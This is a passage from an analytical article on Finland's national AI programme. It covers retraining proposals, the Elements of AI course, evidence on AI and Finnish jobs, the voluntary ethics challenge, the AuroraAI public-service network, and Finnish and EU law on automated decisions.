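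Some Finnish career advice still reflects the older view. In the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health's *Artificial intelligence and demographic change are shaping the work life*, Tuomo Alasoini, who co-wrote the 2018 chapter on ethics, calls creative and social intelligence a person's best security. This is more plausible for social intelligence than for creative intelligence, because AI systems now compete directly in creative work.

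### Who should pay for retraining, and who should choose it

The group's most ambitious proposal was a skills account or voucher for everyone of working age, including entrepreneurs and unemployed people. Holders would spend it on courses of their choice, and training providers would compete for their business. The state, employers and employees would share the cost. The group suggested that the Employment Fund, which was about to take over the funds for unemployment insurance and adult education, could run the scheme.

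A voucher was meant to settle whether employers or employees should control training. Employers know best which skills they will need, and much learning happens at work, which are reasons for them to organise and pay for training. But they have little reason to teach skills that would help employees find jobs elsewhere, which employees need if they are laid off. Giving employees the money removes that conflict, but it relies on them to judge which skills will be in demand, and the group thought employers were better placed to do so. The group proposed dividing power and responsibility between employers and employees, and left the detailed rules for later.

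The final report added a right to a week of study, once a year on average, during which the employer would keep paying wages. Opinions differed on whether the employer or the state should pay for the course. The training would lead to small certificates, or "driving licences", that show what a person has learned. Employers could recognise these more easily than a list of courses, and employment services' software could use them to match people with vacancies.

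Job matching was central to the group's plan for people with few skills. The group wanted employment services to suggest better jobs to people already in work, because each person who moved up would leave an easier job open for someone else. The final report also proposed lower taxes on low-wage work, or wage subsidies like those in Sweden.

The group rejected a popular proposal for a legal category of "light entrepreneurs" between employees and the self-employed. Supporters were thinking of people who find work through online platforms. About 152,000 people, 6% of those in work, were self-employed in 2013, up by 32,000 since 2000. The group objected that light entrepreneurs would have an employee's protection and an entrepreneur's opportunities, which would give them an unfair advantage over small companies that bear their own risks. New categories would also create new borderline cases.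 The group preferred to make social security more predictable for people who move between roles.

It cited temporary agency work as a precedent. The agencies' early practices in the 1990s were sometimes illegal, but the larger agencies reformed the industry without a special legal status for their workers. The comparison is imperfect because an agency worker clearly has an employer, while disputes over platform work are often about whether the worker has one.

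### What became of the proposals

In 2018 the working group recommended creating the voucher. A year later, before the programme had ended, the steering group asked only that somebody "explore" whether every working-age Finn could have one, although it still called the wider learning reform the working group's most far-reaching recommendation.

The Marin government reformed continuous learning, but without a universal voucher. It set up a Service Centre for Continuous Learning and Employment, which opened in 2021 and funds courses for working-age people. The centre, a state agency, therefore decides which training to buy, a choice the voucher would have left to the learner. Support for the reform also came from outside the programme. The *Government Report on the Future, Part 2*, for example, called for a model of lifelong learning for all population groups.

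Support for individual learners has since shrunk. The Employment Fund used to pay an adult education allowance to employees who took leave to study, but the Orpo government closed the allowance to new applicants in August 2024. Finland also did not introduce a general right to a paid study week.

Three other recommendations fared better:

- **Compulsory education.** The group wanted it to cover upper secondary school, so that nobody would enter working life with only basic schooling. Finland raised the leaving age to 18 in 2021. Politicians were already debating the idea in 2018.
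- **Job matching.** Job Market Finland, a public website that opened in 2022, compares jobseekers' profiles with vacancies.
- **Employment status.** Finnish law still has no separate category for light entrepreneurs.

### Elements of AI

The best-known training linked to the programme is Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor opened in spring 2018. Reaktor's education business is now called MinnaLearn. The course covers machine learning, neural networks, what AI can and cannot do, and how it affects society. Participants need no programming skills or advanced mathematics. The University of Helsinki estimates in *Elements of AI online course now available in Ukrainian* that the course takes about 30 hours. It would fit into the paid study week, which Finland never introduced.

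The original aim was to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people, according to FCAI's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* (2023). During its presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2019, Finland gave the course to the rest of the EU, and the European Commission translated it into the EU's official languages. The target became 1% of EU citizens, about 4.5 million people. The pandemic delayed the launch in many countries, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*.

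Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that more than 2 million people from over 170 countries had registered for the course by July 2026. Even if all of them were EU citizens, that would be less than half the EU target. Far fewer have finished it. The Nomad Today reported the ministry's figures for the EU in May 2021, and the Czech organisation prg.ai gives a more recent national count in *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*.

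| Area | Enrolled | Completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, May 2021 | 244,902 | About 39,000 | 15.9% |
| Czechia | 37,288 | 11,498 | 31% |

If these two rates are typical, somewhere between 320,000 and 620,000 of the 2 million have completed the course.

Official statements often blur the difference between starting the course and completing it. The ministry's release gives "more than two per cent" of Finns as having attended, while The Nomad Today quotes a statement that about 2% have completed it. The first is far more plausible. Two per cent of Finns is about 110,000 people, and producing that many graduates at the EU's completion rate would take almost 700,000 enrolments, equal to an eighth of the population. Finland clearly passed its 1% target if everyone who started is counted. If only those who finished are counted, about half of the participants would have had to complete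 the course to pass it, a much higher rate than in Czechia.

A certificate shows that someone worked through the material, but not how much they learned. Measuring that would require testing people before and after the course, and preferably again some months later. The IMF reports that digital skills are higher in Finland than in other European countries, but that comparison can't show whether the course contributed.

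Elements of AI reached groups that are usually underrepresented in computer science. About 40% of participants are women, more than double the average for computer science courses, according to Elements of AI, and a quarter are over 45. But the course is a 30-hour introduction and can't retrain a million people for new occupations.

### AI and Finnish jobs since 2022

Finnish studies have so far found no job losses from generative AI. Most come from the economic research institute Etla, which uses the Incomes Register, a record of almost all wages paid in Finland. *The Effects of Generative AI Are Not Yet Visible* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2024) found that over 20 months earnings rose faster in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others, with no difference in employment. *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* (2025) extended the period to two years after the launch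 of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found no significant difference in pay or employment between more and less exposed occupations among all wage earners.

AI may affect young workers in particular, by doing the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the analysis with monthly data on about 1.3 million private-sector employees up to September 2025. Their main measure counts a task as exposed if a language model, in some cases with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes.

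Employment among Finns aged 26 to 30 fell slightly, but by about as much in the least exposed occupations as in the most exposed. Among people over 50 it rose by nearly 20%, also with little difference by exposure. Kauhanen and Rouvinen also compared occupations within the same companies, to rule out the effect of exposed companies having a good or bad year. In this comparison, young people's employment had, if anything, grown more in the exposed occupations. Employment trends were similar under a second measure of exposure, based on how people actually use Anthropic's Claude.

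It is less clear why Finland differs from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence Has Not Impacted Youth Labor Market Outcomes in Finland*, a policy brief by Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), credits the Nordic labour market model and strong employment protection. Employment protection can explain why companies keep their staff, but it doesn't oblige them to hire graduates. American research cited in the brief found that junior employment fell mainly because companies hired more slowly, not because they dismissed people. Slow adoption of AI could be a simpler explanation, although Finnish employees used it at work about as much as those in several other countries.

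The first part of the 2018 forecast, that few jobs would vanish, has therefore been right so far, but probably not for the reason the group gave. If a low share of routine work had protected Finland, Germany should have fared worse. Yet German research cited by Kauhanen and Rouvinen also found no meaningful losses on average, although less expert workers faced a higher risk. These studies concern generative AI, so they don't rule out that industrial robots have affected the two countries differently. The Finnish data also end before the sharp rise in companies' use of AI that official statistics recorded in spring 2026.

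The prediction that nearly every job would change is starting to come true. The share of employed Finns who had used generative AI at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. *AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association with the Well-Being* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found no sign that AI makes Finnish employees feel worse, but warned that this could change as more people use it.

There is less evidence on the mismatch between skills and jobs, because studies of pay and employment don't measure whether jobseekers have the skills employers want. Researchers at Tampere University followed 2,109 Finnish workers through three surveys and interviewed 54 people in six organisations. Their study, *AI transforms work in Finland*, reports that AI adoption has been relatively slow and remains concentrated among highly educated employees. If that continues, the people Soininvaara's group most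 wanted to retrain will get the least practice with AI at work.

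## Ethics, public services and the law

In October 2018 the programme's ethics group launched the "ethics challenge", which asked companies to write ethical principles for their own use of AI. Meeri Haataja, who led the group, also ran Saidot, a company that helps organisations manage their use of AI.

### What companies promised

Companies that took up the challenge received guidance material and contact with others doing the same work. Ruckenstein and Velkova (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, give examples of the questions companies were meant to consider, such as whether training data are biased and who is responsible for AI's decisions. Each company chose its own answers. The programme did not check whether companies followed their principles, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

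Haataja's group wanted every company that develops or uses AI in Finland to consider its responsibility for the technology. The final report of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment counts 66 companies in the challenge, but its appendix lists 67 names. Some of these, including the Tax Administration, the benefits agency Kela and the City of Espoo, are not companies. Five of the companies employed members of the ethics group.

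The software company Digia published its principles in March 2019, under the headings of openness and responsibility, transparency, assessability of impacts, and respect for privacy. It promised, for example, to help customers trace the grounds for a decision and check the data behind it. The promise is sensible, but an outsider would struggle to show that Digia had broken it, because the text doesn't define how much help is enough. The privacy principle is firmer, mainly because it refers to existing legal duties.

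A little over three months after the launch, the programme asked participants what had changed. Every company that replied had started writing principles, and many planned to apply them abroad. The ministry concluded that the challenge had influenced international operations, but plans alone don't support that claim. It didn't report how many companies replied, and companies that had done nothing had the least reason to reply. The companies had all volunteered, so some would probably have written principles anyway.

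The survey also did not measure conduct. Espoo and the IT company Tieto, which both joined the challenge, had already analysed anonymised health, social care and early education data covering 520,000 people, and found about 280 factors that could help predict a need for child welfare services. The experiment raised difficult ethical questions, and Espoo said it needed ethical guidance before using such a system to alert staff to families at risk. Tieto used what it had learned to develop a commercial AI platform. Following up on what Espoo and Tieto did next would have revealed more about the challenge than asking whether they had started a document.

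### The case for self-regulation

Haataja's group thought the international debate wrongly treated ethics as an obstacle to innovation. It believed that uncertainty about the rules was slowing the use of AI in Finland, and that clear rules would help people trust AI and so create demand for it. In thisisFINLAND's *Finnish specialist helps make artificial intelligence human-centric*, Haataja similarly argues that hopes for the data economy will fail unless people trust AI to serve their wellbeing. Finland seemed a good place to test this because more than four in five Finns trust their fellow citizens, the highest share in the EU.

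The group also argued that one company can seldom guarantee that a whole AI service is ethical, because several companies usually contribute to it. The group therefore wanted industry associations to promote and supervise self-regulation.

The argument about uncertainty supports legislation at least as well as self-regulation. If 67 organisations write their own principles, their customers face 67 sets of rules. In *Suomen tekoälyohjelman 2017–2019 eettiset ulottuvuudet* ("The ethical dimensions of Finland's AI programme 2017–2019"), Raskulla also asked which aim should give way when ethics and economic growth conflict. The final report treats ethics as a source of competitiveness and so leaves the question unanswered. The programme's slogan was that AI is the new electricity, but to Raskulla it looked more like "the new Nokia". Raskulla also thought the programme largely used "human-centred"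 to mean customer-centred. It said a lot about convenient services and privacy, but offered few concrete measures for people in a weaker position.

Finnish law already gave people some binding protection against discrimination, whether or not a company had ethical principles. In 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. It relied on a score based partly on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, without looking at his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In April 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

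Haataja's group did not want to leave everything to companies, so it asked the government to put a ministry in charge of assessing the ethical effects of AI and to appoint a national council on the ethics of technology. The council would coordinate experts from different fields and promote AI that respected human rights and made Finland more competitive, two aims that Raskulla thought could conflict. The proposal did not give the council power to investigate complaints or stop a project. The council does not appear to have been set up, although narrower bodies, such as FCAI's ethics advisory board, have discussed some of the same questions.

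### Finland's part in EU policy

The programme's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, also led the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out four principles based on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. They were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them in its preamble.

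It is much less clear that the Finnish programme influenced the expert group. The programme held a workshop on the group's draft in Helsinki in January 2019, and its final report calls the draft "an excellent basis for national application", so ideas were also moving from Brussels to Helsinki. Raskulla also found that the EU guidelines gave more weight to fundamental rights and vulnerable groups than the programme did. Ala-Pietilä may have brought Finnish ideas to the expert group, but showing this would require tracing a specific proposal from the programme to the group.

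Finland was active in European cooperation on AI. In spring 2018 it signed one declaration on AI with most EU countries and another with its Nordic and Baltic neighbours. That August, Prime Minister Sipilä and President Emmanuel Macron of France issued a joint statement urging EU countries to respond to people's ethical concerns. In October, political leaders from 22 countries attended an AI conference in Helsinki. The steering group wanted the digital economy to be a main theme of Finland's EU Council presidency in 2019. During that presidency, Finland gave the Elements of AI course to the rest of the EU. This activity doesn't show that Finland changed EU policy, because many governments were pursuing the same aims.

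### AuroraAI and the student who moves

The programme's main proposal for public services was AuroraAI, which the Ministry of Finance ran separately. After a preliminary study in 2018–2019, the Marin government made it a three-year programme from January 2020. The ministry wanted to organise services around events in people's lives, so that people no longer had to go from office to office.

One of the first trials was about moving to a place of study, which the Ministry of Finance (2019) included as a case in its plan for AuroraAI. A student who moves to another town may need a flat, student aid, a new registered address and local health care, all from different organisations. AuroraAI was meant to connect these organisations' digital services. The final report by Ruostetsaari (2023), in *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti*, describes the parts that developers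 built. For the student, they might have worked like this:

1. The student tells a chatbot or another participating service about the move.
2. An AuroraAI account manages the profile details that the student's services need.
3. A recommendation engine suggests services that suit the situation.
4. A shared interface lets the different organisations' services exchange information.

Early plans went much further, describing a "digital twin" of each citizen, a model built from personal data that would help people choose services and make decisions about their lives.

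Data protection law made even the simpler version difficult. Under the GDPR, each organisation in the network was responsible for the personal data it processed, so Kela could not pass a student's benefit records to a housing service just because both had joined AuroraAI. The preliminary study had already called the law on sharing and combining personal data "very challenging", but the two organisations building the network did not begin regular meetings on data protection until autumn 2021. AuroraAI also lacked strong electronic identification, and evaluators thought this had made it less useful to authorities. Without such identification, a service can't verify the student's identity, so it can give general advice but can't safely use the student's records.

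A competition law study in December 2021 examined whether a state-funded network might distort the market for digital services. It found no significant effect and suggested that companies were unlikely to build such a network themselves. According to the study, the ministry still had to make sure it had a legal basis for running the network.

The government budgeted €11.2 million for AuroraAI in 2020–2022, of which the programme spent €9.7 million. Another €750,000 planned for maintenance in 2023 would bring total spending to about €10.5 million. Around 85% of the budget was for technology and related studies.

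According to Santeri Räisänen, a technology researcher at the University of Helsinki, in FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), the network ended up operating only as an add-on to Zekki, an online service in which young people answer ten questions about their wellbeing. In some larger municipalities, AuroraAI added a recommendation to the advice that social workers had compiled, but it always recommended outreach youth work, whatever the user had answered.

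One of the strongest critics was the sociologist Aaro Tupasela, who had been a member of AuroraAI's ethics group. Tupasela writes in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* that the programme never produced any AI that people could test in practice, and that a main contractor withdrew because its deliverables were unclear. Tupasela also objected to the original aim of helping people to "improve" themselves, because this requires a standard of what a good or productive citizen is, which government officials would have set.

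The official assessment, by consultants hired by the ministry, was more favourable. It found that AuroraAI had delivered the required outputs and that most pilots had succeeded, although the programme's goals were so general that success was hard to judge. The pilots did not lead to wide use, even if they worked technically. At the start of 2023, DigiFinland, the state company offering the chatbot and other user interfaces, had orders from only the police and the prison service. In February, AuroraAI's steering group judged the programme a success, according to minutes from the Ministry of Finance (2023). Eight months later, it was announced that the network would close at the end of the year.

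Niko Ruostetsaari, who had helped to coordinate AuroraAI and wrote the final report, defended the programme at a public discussion that November. He described it as an experiment whose main results were lessons about the law on government use of data. He called the critics' fears "dystopian fantasy" based on early plans, not on the technology developers built. This is a fair reply to the charge of surveillance, because AuroraAI never built a digital twin of anyone, but it also implies that the most ambitious part of the plan did not happen. When an audience member asked about costs and results, the ministry answered that the technology had cost €10 million and the results were online.

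At the same event, Tupasela asked whether such services needed AI at all. The student who moves might need little more than a clear list of offices, forms and deadlines. The state's service website, Suomi.fi, already publishes guides of this kind for various life events.

### From principles to binding rules

In September 2018, a month before the ethics challenge began, Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Maija Sakslin asked for an explanation of automated tax decisions. Her office oversees whether authorities obey the law. The Tax Administration had corrected the mistakes by automated systems involved in two earlier complaints, but Sakslin was worried about the procedure itself. Decision letters gave no reasons and listed only general service numbers. Taxpayers who called reached an official who had taken no part in the decision and had no detailed information about it.

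The Tax Administration joined the ethics challenge while Sakslin was still investigating. Its own principles could not settle whether the law allowed it to automate decisions, or which official was responsible for an automated decision. In November 2019 Sakslin concluded that the automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis.

Ruckenstein and Velkova describe a related problem at Kela. Kela pays about €15.5 billion in benefits a year under more than 200 pieces of regulation, which contain over 20 interpretations of "income". It was considering machine learning trained on its previous decisions. Such a system estimates the likely outcome of a claim from similar cases, so Kela would have to explain to applicants why it had decided their claims on the basis of a probability.

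Parliament amended the Administrative Procedure Act and related laws to regulate automated decisions by public authorities, with effect from 1 May 2023. An authority may now let software decide a case only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. Software can check whether an applicant's income is below a fixed limit, but an official has to judge whether someone had a good reason for missing a deadline. People must write the decision rules in advance, on the basis of the law, so a model that has learned its rules from old cases can't make the final decision. The authority must tell the person concerned that the decision was automated, and must normally let them ask for a review free of charge.

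The EU's AI Act added rules for companies as well as authorities. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or their right to essential public benefits. In May 2025, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government submits to Parliament legislation to implement the first phase of EU* (2025) announced the Finnish bill on supervision and fines. The resulting law came into force on 1 January 2026. It divides supervision among existing authorities by field, with the transport and communications agency Traficom as the central contact point. The authorities can demand information, carry out inspections, order companies to correct or withdraw a system, and impose fines. A separate board decides on fines above €100,000.

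Some voluntary work continued alongside the legislation. In 2020 Helsinki opened a public register, built with Saidot, that explains which AI systems the city uses and how. The University of Helsinki created a free online course, Ethics of AI, and AuroraAI helped make it available in Finnish and Swedish.

### AI in public administration today

Public bodies now have more detailed advice than the ethics challenge offered. The Ministry of Finance has issued guidance on generative AI for public administration, and Suomi.fi has a guide to using AI responsibly. *The Tax Administration's principles for responsible use of AI* refer to tax procedure law and the principles of good administration as well as the agency's own ethics. These legal references give taxpayers a firmer basis for complaint than a promise to be transparent.

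The public has also had some say. In autumn 2025, nearly 6,500 people took part in an online discussion about AI organised by the public innovation fund Sitra and the technology company Reaktor. According to Reaktor's *Finns want AI in public services to be transparent, European, and human-led* (2026), participants broadly agreed on values, and the organisers used the results to write a rulebook for language models in public services. This was an improvement on 2019, when the steering group complained that experts dominated the debate on AI ethics. But people who join such a discussion may not be typical Finns, and Reaktor itself builds digital services.

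A 2026 plan aims to make public administration AI-based and 20% more productive by 2031, a much larger goal than AuroraAI's. That would require productivity to grow by about 3.7% a year for five years. Progress will be hard to measure, because most public services have no market price. An agency that processes more applications with the same staff looks more productive, even if it makes more mistakes and faces more appeals later. The 2023 rules also limit where the gains can come from. AI can sort applications, summarise documents and draft replies, but officials still have to decide the cases that need judgement.
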